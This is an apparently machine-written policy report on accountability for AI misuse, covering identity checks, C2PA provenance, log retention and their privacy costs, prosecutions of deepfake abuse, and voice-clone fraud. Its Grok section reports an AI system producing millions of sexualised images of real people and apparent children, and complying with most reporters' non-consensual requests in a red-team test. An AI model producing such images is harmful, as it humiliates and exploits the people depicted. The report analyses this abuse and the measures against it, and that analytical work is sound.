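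Commenters who logged in through a social network account, with a profile that other readers could open, were abusive 10.7% of the time, compared with 17.0% for everyone else. They chose to log in that way, so they may have been politer to begin with. People may also care more about what their friends think than about a small risk of prosecution.

In August 2012, South Korea's Constitutional Court unanimously struck down a law requiring people to use their real names online because it discouraged dissent (Lee, 2012, *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*).

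The Korean results are only a partial guide to AI misuse, because swearing at a politician is much less serious than making a fake nude, and the penalties and social disapproval differ too. The results are most relevant to casual abusers who act on impulse. They suggest that making such people identifiable does not deter many of them by itself, perhaps because most people who posted an insult could still expect to get away with it. We can infer little from the results about a security consultant who would lose his livelihood if OpenAI withdrew his access.

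### False details, borrowed accounts and local models

Somebody who wants to avoid identification can sign up with a disposable email address and hide his IP address, or use a stolen identity document where the provider demands one. He can also borrow a friend's account or buy one. The log then leads to the wrong person, which is why the search of the suspect's phone mattered in the Pennsylvania case.

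A suspended user can also come back under another name. In April 2026, a woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe asked a court to make the company block a ChatGPT user, check that he had not opened new accounts and tell her if he tried to return. Her application, *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026*, also asked for his complete chat logs. A provider that knows its users only by email address would find it hard to guarantee that a blocked user stays off its service.

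Strict checks may drive abusers to other services. In South Korea, some posted on foreign websites that the real-name rule did not cover, according to Infopackets' *'Real Name Only' Policy Killed in South Korea*, which cites the BBC. With AI, such switching could increase the harm. Suppose 1,000 people try to make a fake nude with a mainstream service whose filter stops 900 of them. If the service introduces document checks, 200 of the 1,000 might go to an unfiltered site instead. Of the 800 who stay, the filter stops 720. The number who succeed rises from 100 to 280, and the provider can identify only 80 of them. The increase would be smaller if some of the 200 would have switched anyway after a refusal. Trusted access mostly avoids this problem, because nobody has to show a passport to use the filtered version.

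A person who runs an open-weight model on his own computer leaves no record with any AI provider, but he may leave one when he shares the result. In October 2025, the messaging service Discord reported an account that had sent another user an abuse image that may have been AI-generated. The report included an IP address. Nashville police subpoenaed the subscriber's details, which led them to a house where they arrested a man the following August, without needing to know which model had made the picture.

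## What each strategy costs in privacy and anonymity

The subscriber records that led Nashville police to a suspect exist for millions of other people, nearly all of whom have sent nothing illegal. A company that logs requests or checks passports has to do so before it knows who will abuse its system, so most of the people who lose privacy to accountability measures are innocent. Prevention can intrude less, though a filter also has to scan what people write.

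### Who can read each record

The tools for tracing an output reveal very different amounts to different people:

| Tool | What it reveals | Who holds it | How long it lasts | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark that names only a model | A certain company's system was probably involved | Anyone with a copy of the content | As long as the pattern survives | Anyone who may use the detector |
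| Content Credential | The tool or device, often the time, sometimes a place, name or account | Anyone with the file, and sometimes an online repository | As long as somebody keeps a copy | Anyone with the file |
| User log | The account, prompts, answers and IP addresses | The provider | From about a month to several years | The provider's staff; police and people who sue, with the right legal order |
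| Verified identity | A legal name, often with an ID document and a picture of the user's face | The provider or a company that checks identities for it | Depends on the company | The same people as for the log |

A user log reveals far more than a Content Credential, but outsiders normally need a legal order to see the log, while anyone with a copy of a file can read its credential. A woman hiding from a violent former husband may have more to fear from a credential that shows where she took a photograph than from a log of everything she has asked a chatbot.

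Courts can override a company's promise to delete a log. OpenAI normally erases a ChatGPT conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep deleted conversations as possible evidence, although the users had no part in the dispute. OpenAI had to do so until late September. Anthropic's 2025 policy let it keep a conversation for up to two years if its software flagged a breach of the rules, so a mistaken flag could also prolong storage.

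### The film-maker's name in the file

*C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* (WITNESS, July 2026) describes seven scenarios in which signed records could expose people who make or check content. WITNESS says around thirty experts reviewed the paper. The scenarios are fictional, so they show what could go wrong but not how often it does.

Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes several examples. In one, a documentary film-maker uses C2PA software because her distributors require it. She enters her name, email address and country when she installs it. By default, the software attaches her account details to every file she exports, and the setting that prevents this is in an advanced menu she has never opened. Months later she films a confrontation between managers and workers who are trying to organise. She has not used AI at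 all, but when she sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, the file includes her name.

Leaving out the name doesn't always protect anonymity. In another scenario, a human rights group removes personal details from its footage of war crimes, but the credential still shows which tool signed the footage. The group has published other work under its own name with the same tool, and few people in the region use that tool, so a hostile government can guess who filmed the footage.

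Several harmless details can have the same effect when combined. Suppose somebody posts an anonymous video from a city of a million people. If one resident in a thousand owns the model of camera used, and one in a hundred was in the district where the video was shot that evening, only about ten people fit both descriptions, assuming the two are unrelated.

Viewers can leave traces too. If checking software fetches a credential from a remote server, the server can record the viewer's IP address, the time and the file. A repressive government could use such a log to identify people who viewed footage of a police shooting.

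This is avoidable when the credential is still inside the file, because software can check it on the viewer's own device. C2PA (2025) also recommends storing proof in the file that the signer's certificate was valid, so the viewer's software may not need to contact the certificate authority. But if a platform has stripped the credential, the software has to use a watermark or fingerprint to look for a copy in an online repository. It can send the server the whole picture or only a short identifier, and even the identifier may reveal which picture the viewer is checking. Online repositories make credentials more durable but give the people who check them somewhat less privacy.

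### How optional identity is in practice

C2PA's designers reply that nobody has to include a name. Under C2PA's guiding principles, its specifications must not require anyone's identity, and tools must tell users what they record and get their informed consent. In January 2024, the designers removed references to people and organisations from the core specification (Kaye and Dixon, 2025, *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*). A separate working group now writes the rules for adding identities.

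Google's Pixel 10 phones are a fairly hard test of this reply, because their camera app attaches a credential to every JPEG photograph. In *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, Lynch and Hanna (2025) say Google's certificate servers check that the phone and app are genuine without requiring a user account, and don't log IP addresses. The phone uses a new key and certificate for each photograph, so nobody can match two photographs by their keys. Lynch and Hanna say even Google cannot link pictures to their owner or to each other.

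In *Privacy for C2PA signers*, Paquin (2026) is less reassuring about this type of design. One-use certificates stop viewers from linking two photographs, but the authority that issued a certificate can still recognise it. Both accounts can be true if Google keeps no records connecting certificates to people. Users then have to trust Google's policy, and a government could try to make Google change it.

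Adobe lets users decide whether to add a name or social media account to a credential. But according to Adobe's *Manage Preferences*, a creator can use a credential to ask AI companies not to train on her work only if she includes a verified identity or at least one social media account, so an artist who wants to stay anonymous can't make the request this way.

Unlike the film-maker's software, both companies' tools leave the name out unless the user adds it. Other companies may choose differently, since each implementer decides what to embed, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Frequently-asked questions*. WITNESS adds that the specifications include no way to consent to, or opt out of, the traces that signing and checking can leave on servers.

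The designers' other answer is redaction, which permanently removes statements from a credential. C2PA gives the example of a human rights organisation deleting details about a photographer. Kaye and Dixon note that nobody can redact the list of actions taken on the file, such as crops and colour changes, and that the credential shows that somebody removed something. Redaction also doesn't change copies that people have already shared, and the film-maker would have to know that the credential contained her name.

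A law can make identity compulsory even if the technical standard leaves it optional. Leonard Rosenthol, who chairs C2PA's technical working group, told Kaye that anyone can mandate the standard's use, though C2PA advises lawmakers to require provenance in general instead. WITNESS warns that, without any change to the standard, a government could make journalists register with a national authority before their work could carry verified credentials. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists laws that force journalists to register their identity among the ways governments suppress dissent.

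WITNESS thinks the more likely danger in the near term is that a well-meaning regulator will require C2PA without understanding what it can reveal. The EU has been fairly careful so far. In January 2026, WITNESS asked it to keep personally identifiable information out of marks by default, and the final Code tells signatories to leave out most privacy-sensitive details.

### Why South Korea's court rejected the real-name rule

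People with unpopular opinions or damaging information might speak only if they can stay anonymous. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court overturned a $100 fine for a woman who had handed out unsigned leaflets against a school tax. The court treated anonymity as protection against retaliation, even though some people would abuse it.

South Korea's real-name rule was a compromise. People could hide their identity from other readers by using a nickname, but this didn't protect those who mainly feared the government, because the authorities could still identify them. The Constitutional Court rejected the rule in August 2012. Lee reports that the judges thought people would keep their dissent to themselves for fear of punishment.

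The court also found that the rule violated users' right to control their personal information and website operators' freedom of speech, according to Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012) reports that the court considered the rule a prior restraint and found that it had done little to reduce anonymous defamation. Critics usually raise the prior-restraint objection against filters, but it can also apply to a tracing measure that requires people to identify themselves before they speak.

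The ruling leaves room for narrower checks. Choi reports in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System* that in 2022 the same court voted five to four to uphold real-name checks on message boards run by public institutions. A rule covering a few dangerous AI tools would be easier to defend than one covering every chatbot, especially if it demonstrably reduced abuse.

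### Stolen identity documents

Companies that check identities collect documents that are valuable to thieves. In July 2011, hackers stole data on about 35 million users of Nate and Cyworld, two services in South Korea, a country of about 50 million people.

Age and identity checks have led to similar losses since. In July 2025, Tea, an American app on which women warn each other about men, lost about 72,000 images to hackers. About 13,000 of them were selfies and identity documents that women had sent to verify their accounts. In October 2025, Discord announced that hackers might have obtained pictures of about 70,000 users' government IDs through an outside customer support company. Many of these users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision about their age.

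Neither company provides AI, but an AI provider that checks passports faces the same danger. The Discord case also shows that a company has to protect its suppliers' copies as well as its own. Victims can't change their faces the way they can change a stolen password.

The risk grows with the number of companies that keep copies. If each has an independent 2% chance of a breach in a given year, a person who has shown a passport to ten of them has an 18% chance of being affected by at least one breach. This is a good reason to let people verify their identity once and reuse the result.

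### What filters cost in privacy

A filter can work without identifying the user. It can score a prompt, refuse it and keep nothing, which reveals much less than a permanent log. Users lose more privacy when the provider stores the flagged prompts, links them to an account or has employees read them.

If employees reviewed every request blocked by the filter discussed earlier, they would read 950 abusive prompts and 99,990 lawful ones, some of them about illness, sex or family trouble. Requiring two independent filters to agree would reduce the number of lawful prompts they read to about 1,000.

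OpenAI announced in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm others, they send the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm, OpenAI may tell the police. Users who know this may be less frank with a chatbot about violent thoughts they don't intend to act on.

A mistake in scanning uploads can do far more damage when it leads to a police report than when it only blocks the upload. In 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse material, and the company closed his account and reported him. Police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account, so he lost years of email and photographs.

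Some services are designed to hide prompts even from their own operator. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests from Apple devices, decrypts them inside protected hardware so that the model can process them. A filter can run there too and block a request without showing it to any employee. But if the prompt never leaves that hardware, nobody at the company can check whether the filter made a mistake.

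Age checks are another preventive measure, and their mistakes also reduce privacy. Since January 2026, ChatGPT has estimated from users' behaviour whether they are under 18. An adult whom it wrongly treats as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside company. If such a system mistook 1% of 100 million adults for minors, a million people would have to choose between a restricted service and an identity check.

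### Proving one fact without giving a name

A service that needs to know whether somebody is an adult doesn't need her name or date of birth. A digital credential can separate the two:

1. An issuer, such as a passport office, checks her documents once and signs a credential that she keeps on her phone.
2. A website asks whether she is over 18.
3. Her phone calculates a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she has a valid credential saying so without revealing the credential itself.
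4. The website verifies the proof with the issuer's public key.

The website receives only confirmation that an adult is present. With the right design, the issuer and the website can't identify that person even if they compare records. The European Commission published a prototype age-checking app in July 2025, with plans to add zero-knowledge proofs later.

A related design can limit each person to one account. The phone combines a secret number in the credential with the name of the service to produce a pseudonym that is always the same on that service but different on every other. If a provider bans the pseudonym, the user can't come back with a new email address. The woman suing OpenAI as Jane Doe wanted to prevent that kind of return. A banned user could still borrow somebody else's credential, however, and the provider never learns the user's name, so it can't give the name to her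 or to the police.

Paquin proposes similar methods for photographers. In one, a news agency's photographer could prove that she belongs to its trusted network without revealing which member she is, even to the agency. The agency may want this because a court can't compel it to reveal a name it doesn't know. Paquin has built prototypes, but current C2PA checkers would have to be modified to read the resulting files.

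### Shorter storage and disclosure by court order

Providers can also keep logs for less time. Suppose victims discover half of the remaining fake images every 30 days. A provider that keeps its log for 30 days can then help with 50% of cases, one that keeps it for 90 days with 88%, and one that keeps it for 180 days with 98%. Going from 90 to 180 days doubles the stored data but adds only about 11 percentage points. The best period depends on how quickly victims find the images, and a picture that circulates in a private group may stay hidden for years.

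The provider could also store a fingerprint of each image instead of the image and its prompt. It could still match a suspicious image to an account, and anyone who stole the log would find it much harder to learn what people had asked for. But investigators would lose the prompt, which is often the best evidence of what the user intended.

Requiring a court order protects users from curious officials and weak civil claims, but not from hackers or dishonest employees. The provider could add some protection by encrypting each user's name and splitting the key among three independent institutions, at least two of which would have to cooperate to decrypt the name. They would do so only after a judge approved.

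Each design gives up some traceability in return for privacy:

| Design | What still works | What investigators lose |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous proof of age | Keeping children out | The user's name, and any link between visits |
| One pseudonym per person and service | Banning repeat offenders | The name, and links between services |
| One-use certificates | Showing that a genuine device took a picture | Links between pictures, unless the issuer kept records |
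| Zero-knowledge proof of a trusted signer | Showing that the picture is unaltered and the signer trusted | The signer's identity, even with the issuer's help |
| Short storage | Tracing recent output | Cases that victims discover late |
| Encrypted names with a split key | Naming a suspect after a court order | Speed, and any case in which two institutions won't cooperate |

Only the last two designs still let a court obtain the name of someone who made a fake nude. They also leave dissidents in some danger, because a government that controls the courts could order disclosure for political reasons.

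## Sexual images of real people and of children

A court that learns who made a fake nude can punish him, but by then the woman in the picture has usually suffered most of the harm. Marks that identify an image as AI-generated also help less with this kind of abuse than with most others, because the picture humiliates her even if everyone who sees it knows it is artificial.

Some of the harm happens even if nobody shares the picture. The maker has used someone's likeness in a way they would have refused, and can threaten to publish the picture at any time. Pictures of children can also exploit earlier abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds child abuse material online and works to remove it. According to its report *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, offenders often train models on pictures of real victims, and analysts often see new images of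 victims they already know.

A mark still has some uses. A teacher could use one to convince her employer that she never posed for a picture. Police who find a marked picture of an unknown child would have some reason to think that there is no child to rescue, though somebody may have made the picture from a real child's photograph.

### The surge on X

The Grok episode is a good test of traceability because the pictures were easy to trace. Users publicly asked Grok's account on X to alter someone's photograph, and Grok publicly posted the result, so anyone could see which system had made the picture and usually which account had asked for it.

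X's owner, Elon Musk, drew attention to the feature on 31 December 2025 by sharing a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from that day to 8 January, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine days.

*Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) reports a 24-hour count of Grok's images by the deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh in the first full week of January. She found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressing images an hour, compared with an average of 79 on the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes. The comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference, because the Grok count includes images that are merely suggestive, while the figure for the other sites covers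 undressing images.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, and the research group AI Forensics also made separate counts. The AI Forensics figures come from Bouchaud (2026), *Grok Unleashed*.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Share of Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oh | 24 hours in early January | Sexually suggestive or undressing images | 85% |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
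| CCDH | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65%, or 3 million |
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of about 20,000 |

The shares differ partly because the definitions differ. CCDH counted images of anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing. The EU ban covers only images of intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so it would not have covered many of these pictures even if it had already applied.

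### Where the figure of 23,000 children comes from

CCDH also produced the most quoted number of the episode. It estimated that Grok's output included "23,000 that appear to depict children", as quoted by SpaceDaily. Vergnolle makes a stronger claim, of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. This turns CCDH's estimate into a minimum and puts all the images in a legal category that CCDH's definition did not test for.

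Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* describes the method. CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 of Grok's images and used an AI tool to pick out the sexualised ones. The results table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* has a row for "Likely Children" with 101 images in it. CCDH then scaled this up to all the images Grok had made, about 4.62 million:

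101 / 20,000 × 4.62 million ≈ 23,300

Because the estimate is based on only 101 images, sampling error alone gives it a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. That range doesn't account for mistakes in judging age, which are easy to make with teenagers and young adults. CCDH also did not look at the prompts, so it could not distinguish altered photographs of real children from pictures of children who do not exist.

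Bouchaud searched by hand and found 30 images of young people in minimal attire among about 20,000, less than a third of CCDH's rate. But that sample ended on 1 January, when the surge had barely started, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) applied the legal test and by 8 January had found nothing from Grok on X that it classed as clearly illegal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Illegal Images Allegedly Made by Musk’s Grok, Watchdog Says* (2026). On the dark web, however, it had found criminal images of girls aged between 11 and 13. Forum users there boasted of having made them with Grok Imagine, the company's image tool, and the IWF thought they probably had, according to its *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026).

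The evidence suggests that Grok made thousands of sexualised images that seemed to show children, and that some people probably used it to make illegal ones. The number of illegal images is unknown, but an image can seriously harm a real child even if it does not meet the legal definition.

### A threat, a paywall and a filter

Musk first responded on 3 January, saying, according to Nolan, that people who made illegal material with Grok would face the same treatment as people who uploaded it. Oh's count came after this warning, so the warning did not visibly stop the abuse. It may have had little effect because it covered only illegal content, and a fake picture of a woman in a bikini is legal in many places. Nolan also noted that nobody knew how the company would hold accounts responsible.

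On 9 January, X limited Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, whose card details make them easier to identify. But Henry Ajder, a British deepfakes expert, told Nolan that people could give false information and use temporary payment methods. The commentator Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, said many of the accounts making sexual images of her were already verified subscribers. A subscription cost $8 a month, and everybody on X could still see the pictures subscribers made, according to 404 Media's *Masterful Gambit*. Grok's separate app and website still produced sexual images.

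Even so, Conger and colleagues report that the limit greatly reduced the number of images. That is only weak evidence for accountability, because a paywall makes the remaining users easier to identify but also keeps most people out, and this one applied to harmless images too.

On 14 January, X announced technical blocks to stop Grok's public account from making images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) reports that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. A paywall would reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce that share so sharply. X had probably started filtering shortly before the announcement.

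The blocks did not cover the Grok app and website, where AI Forensics found that Grok could produce far more explicit pictures than on X. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a mid-January analysis which found that the overwhelming majority of the user-generated content examined showed nudity or sexual activity. Some of this explicit content may have shown invented people or consenting adults.

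Nine Reuters reporters gave Grok photographs of themselves and one another, clothed, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not agreed. The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. If nothing had changed in between, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

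The reporters gave the same or nearly the same requests to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, which refused them all. Refusing them was therefore technically possible in January 2026. The test doesn't show that the rival systems could withstand someone determined to trick them, and in October other researchers found newer models from OpenAI and Google easy to trick.

The Reuters reporters did not ask Grok for full nudity or sex acts, so most of what it produced for them would probably be outside the EU ban.

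### Lawsuits and investigations

In July 2026 Grok's developer, then called xAI, sued a man who it says used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children (Moon, 2026, *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes*). By late November the company had brought at least three such lawsuits (AsiaOne, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*). Even if three lawsuits concerned a thousand images each, the total would equal less than 0.2% of the number of sexualised images of women that Grok posted in nine days. The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, says it also takes action against accounts and notifies the police.

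Virginia and Oregon sued the company, X and other Musk businesses on 23 November. Both states rely on consumer protection law, so they do not have to prove what each user did. Virginia alleges that the companies left out safeguards that are standard in the industry, and that Grok's published instructions included an instruction to "assume good intent". It also alleges that X's statements in January about its new restrictions were misleading, because the app and website still made such images. The company replies that it tests its protections and adjusts them as abusers change tactics, and that people who try to make such material should face prosecution.

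Virginia wants $2,500 for each wilful violation. If the court accepted 10,000 violations, the companies would owe $25 million. The theory resembles what Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues proposed, because the state pursues a provider with money instead of users who are hard to find. But the money would go to the state, and a woman whose picture Grok altered would not automatically receive any.

Regulators have been slow. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), the case was still open on 14 October, with no provisional finding. Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duties about illegal content, after X fixed a separate fault that let some accounts see pornography without an age check. A breach could cost X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

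The European Commission announced its own investigation of X under the Digital Services Act on 26 January. Earlier that month, Canada's privacy commissioner had widened an existing investigation of X to cover the images. Malaysia and Indonesia acted faster by temporarily blocking Grok. Such blocks give a company a reason to change its product quickly, but they also stop people who weren't misusing the product from using it.

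### Why the episode is not a controlled experiment

Several things changed within two weeks, so although the order of events suggests that the threat failed and the filter worked, it doesn't prove it. X introduced the paywall and the filter days apart. Governments opened investigations, newspaper coverage of Grok was mostly about the images, and some users must have lost interest. Nobody knows how many images people would have requested in late January if X had done nothing.

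Researchers also mostly counted public posts, because they can't see what people make privately in an app. If users moved from X to Grok's website, public counts would fall more than the abuse itself. Victims would still have benefited somewhat, because far fewer people see an image that its maker keeps private. X could have learned more about deterrence by showing warnings to a random half of its users, but leaving the tool unfiltered for an experiment would have been hard to justify.

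The evidence on marking AI output is clearer. The pictures came from an account with Grok's name on it, but this didn't protect the victims or deter the users, so a perfect watermark would have added almost nothing. A sanction that users believed in was needed, along with a way to connect anonymous accounts to names, and both were missing.

The episode also fits the idea that small obstacles matter. Anyone could have used a nudification site throughout December, but far more people made sexualised pictures once they could do it with a short reply on a network they already used. Many of them may have thought of it as a joke and would never have looked for a nudification site, and these are the people a refusal is most likely to stop.

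### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The United States has mostly chosen to punish publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, was the first federal law to make it a crime to knowingly publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images without the person's consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, a rule the Federal Trade Commission enforces. The Act does not punish someone who makes a fake nude and keeps it private, so it does not address the harm done by making the image. Free-speech groups worry that people will use the 48-hour rule to get lawful material removed.

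James Strahler, a 38-year-old from Ohio, was the first person convicted under the Act. In September 2026, a federal court sentenced him to 15 years in prison, as Cole reported in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (2026). Investigators had found more than 3,000 real and AI-made abuse images on his devices. He had also stalked and threatened several women, and made and posted sexual images of boys from his area.

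Most of Strahler's 15-year sentence must reflect his other crimes, because the Act's maximum for publishing images is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. Somebody who posts one fake nude of a former girlfriend will probably get a much shorter sentence, if a prosecutor takes the case at all.

The case took about 20 months from the first charges, in January 2025, to the sentence. Police didn't need a watermark to identify Strahler, because he had been calling and texting his victims. But identifying him did not stop the harassment, which continued after his release in January. Local police charged him again in April, and more women came forward in June before the FBI took over. Closer supervision after the first arrest might have spared at least some of those women.

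By July 2026 federal prosecutors had won three cases under the Act, all against men who had targeted several women, according to Raw Story's *Red flags fly over Melania's 'signature tool' for Trump DOJ* (2026), which summarises a report by the legal newsletter Court Watch. Court Watch doubted that the law would be as useful against a classmate or former boyfriend who makes a picture of one person. Prosecutors have limited time and tend to choose offenders with many victims, so a woman who is her abuser's only victim may be the least likely to see him prosecuted.

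Prosecutors have also shut down websites that publish such images. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In May, Dutch authorities took the pornography site Motherless offline after CNN investigated sexual abuse material there. Strahler had several accounts on the site.

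### Prosecutions outside the Act

Older American laws against child abuse material carry much longer sentences. In September 2026 a court in Georgia sentenced a man who had stocked drinks machines in schools to 40 years in prison. *Man sentenced after using AI to make sexual images of minors* (Croft, 2026) reports that he was convicted on 118 counts and that officials said he had used AI to make abuse material of more than 150 victims. The same month a man in Utah was sentenced to five years after police found digitally altered abuse images on his phone, according to *Washington County Man Sentenced to Five Years’ Imprisonment* (Department of Justice, 2026).

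In August 2026 a federal appeals court limited those laws, holding that the First Amendment protects someone who possesses AI-made abuse images at home, as long as they don't depict a real child. Cole notes that the defendant still faces charges of producing and distributing such material. The ruling doesn't protect someone who alters a photograph of a real child. But it makes a picture's origin legally important, because prosecutors may now have to show that the child is real.

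British law is stricter, treating a realistic AI image of child abuse the same way as a photograph. Britain has also made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce such material.

Civil penalties can also work, though slowly. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered a man to pay A$343,500, a serious sum for an individual, for posting fake sexual images of prominent women. But the country's online safety regulator had started the case about two years earlier, in 2023, and the women's cases attracted attention.

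Nobody seems to have measured what share of victims see any result, but the available evidence suggests that it is small. Several women told reporters that X had not answered their complaints about Grok's images. Removal of the picture is the most likely result, but it can come too late or be incomplete. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, at least a week after Grok had made them. Engadget reports that people could still open removed images through their direct web addresses.

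### AI-made images of child abuse

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) has the best public figures on AI-made child sexual abuse material. In 2025 it identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos, of which 4,586 were still images and 3,443 were videos. It had found only 13 videos in 2024, according to its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF assessed 6,310 AI-made images as criminal in those six months, almost 40% more than in the whole of 2025.

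These are counts of what analysts found, which can change even if the amount online does not. The IWF says its totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. Its two-year total implies about 7,000 images and videos in 2024, almost all of them still images, so the number of still images it found fell in 2025 before rising again. The growth in videos is far too large to be explained only by where analysts looked, but the figures do not measure how fast the crime is growing.

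AI images still made up only about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images the IWF acted on in 2025, but they tended to be more extreme. Analysts put 23% of the AI images in the most serious legal category, compared with 15% of the others.

Children are also reporting fake sexual images of themselves more often. In Britain they can ask Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline, to have a sexual image of themselves blocked. It received 420 reports of images that children believed were fake in the first six months of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to the CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. The service helps in either case, because companies can block copies by matching fingerprints of the image, without needing a mark or the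 offender's name.

IWF analysts connect the rise in videos with open-source models. Developers released several video models in 2025, and offenders began using them immediately. The most realistic material often comes from people with powerful computers who have spent months learning to combine different tools. The IWF doesn't record which model made each picture, so this account rests on what its analysts have seen. It is still plausible, because people who run a model themselves avoid filters, logs and the kind of company reports that led police to the suspects in Pennsylvania and Nashville.

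Some people who make such material have help from others or lack technical skill. The IWF found subscription sites that let customers choose among AI models of particular children, some clearly based on known victims. It also found chatbot sites with simulated child characters that could generate criminal images, and members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media. The dark-web users' boasts about Grok Imagine suggest that committed offenders will also use a mainstream tool if its safeguards are weak enough.

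### Reaching casual users, organised services and private models

Refusals by mainstream systems are the best-supported measure against casual users. They stop the image from being made, even by someone who never thinks about the police. But the filter has to cover every way of reaching the model, and X's did not. Prosecution can still help when the victim knows who did it, as schoolchildren and colleagues often do, but it comes months or years later.

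Organised services have to find customers, take payments and stay online, so authorities can act against them without identifying any users. The EU ban, the American seizures and the Dutch action against Motherless all take this approach. App stores can act faster than any of these authorities. Apple and Google had removed other nudification apps, but Engadget reports that they left Grok available in January, even though their own policies prohibit such apps. They apparently enforced those policies more strictly against small developers than against one of the largest companies in the industry.

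Neither filters nor marks do much about a man who runs an open-weight model at home, and someone who has spent months learning to do this won't give up because of an inconvenience. Police can still catch him when he shares or sells the images, leaves them on a device that officers search, or contacts a victim. The British offence of adapting or distributing models for this purpose may also help, because fewer people can build such a model than can use one. If police stop a supplier, his customers have to find another, although the copies they have already downloaded will keep working.

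## Deception, fraud and dangerous technical help

Most scams fail as soon as the victim sees through them, so marks ought to be more useful against fraud and deception than against sexual images. How much either strategy can do depends on four things:

1. whether a system can recognise the harm while it is generating the output
2. whether anyone checks for a mark in time
3. whether investigators can find the offender
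4. whether anyone can undo the damage

### Cloned voices on the telephone

The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 was the first to count AI-related scams separately. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* reports 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, or about $40,000 per complaint. Older adults lost $352 million of that, according to AARP, an American organisation for people over 50.

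Cloned voices account for little of the money lost to AI-assisted fraud. Investment scams made up $632 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. "Distress scams", in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble, cost victims just over $5 million, according to SecureWorld, a cybersecurity news site. The real figure is probably higher, because victims may never learn that the caller used AI. The FBI says its AI figures could be too low.

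Suppose a mother gets a call in which her son seems to say that he has crashed his car and needs money for a lawyer. She receives no file, so there are no Content Credentials to read. The voice may contain a watermark, but telephone networks compress speech and often discard its highest and lowest frequencies, which can damage the watermark. Her phone also has no detector that reads every voice company's watermark. Above all, the caller gives her no time or reason to check.

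Google's Pixel phones have an optional feature that listens for conversation patterns typical of scams and warns the user during the call. It analyzes what the caller asks for, so it can work even if the voice has no watermark or belongs to a human actor. The FBI has also advised families to agree on a secret word to verify each other's identity, which costs nothing and works against any kind of imitation.

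A voice-cloning service can't recognise a scam from the script, since "Mum, I've had an accident" could be a line from a radio play. But it can check whether the speaker agreed to the cloning by asking him to read out a sentence it has just chosen and comparing that recording with the voice to be cloned. This is much easier than establishing whether the woman in an uploaded photograph has consented. *AI Voice Cloning* (Consumer Reports, 2025) examined six companies and found that four had no such technical check. Consumer Reports researchers could clone a voice from a public recording, in some cases after ticking a box. A consent check would stop casual misuse of these services, though professional fraudsters could still use an open-weight voice model.

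Banks can sometimes reverse the loss if the victim acts quickly. In 2023 the FBI's recovery team froze $538 million (71%) of the $758 million at stake in about 3,000 cases, but victims had reported these cases fast enough for a freeze to be worth trying. Reported losses from all internet crime that year were $12.5 billion, so the frozen money was about 4% of the total.

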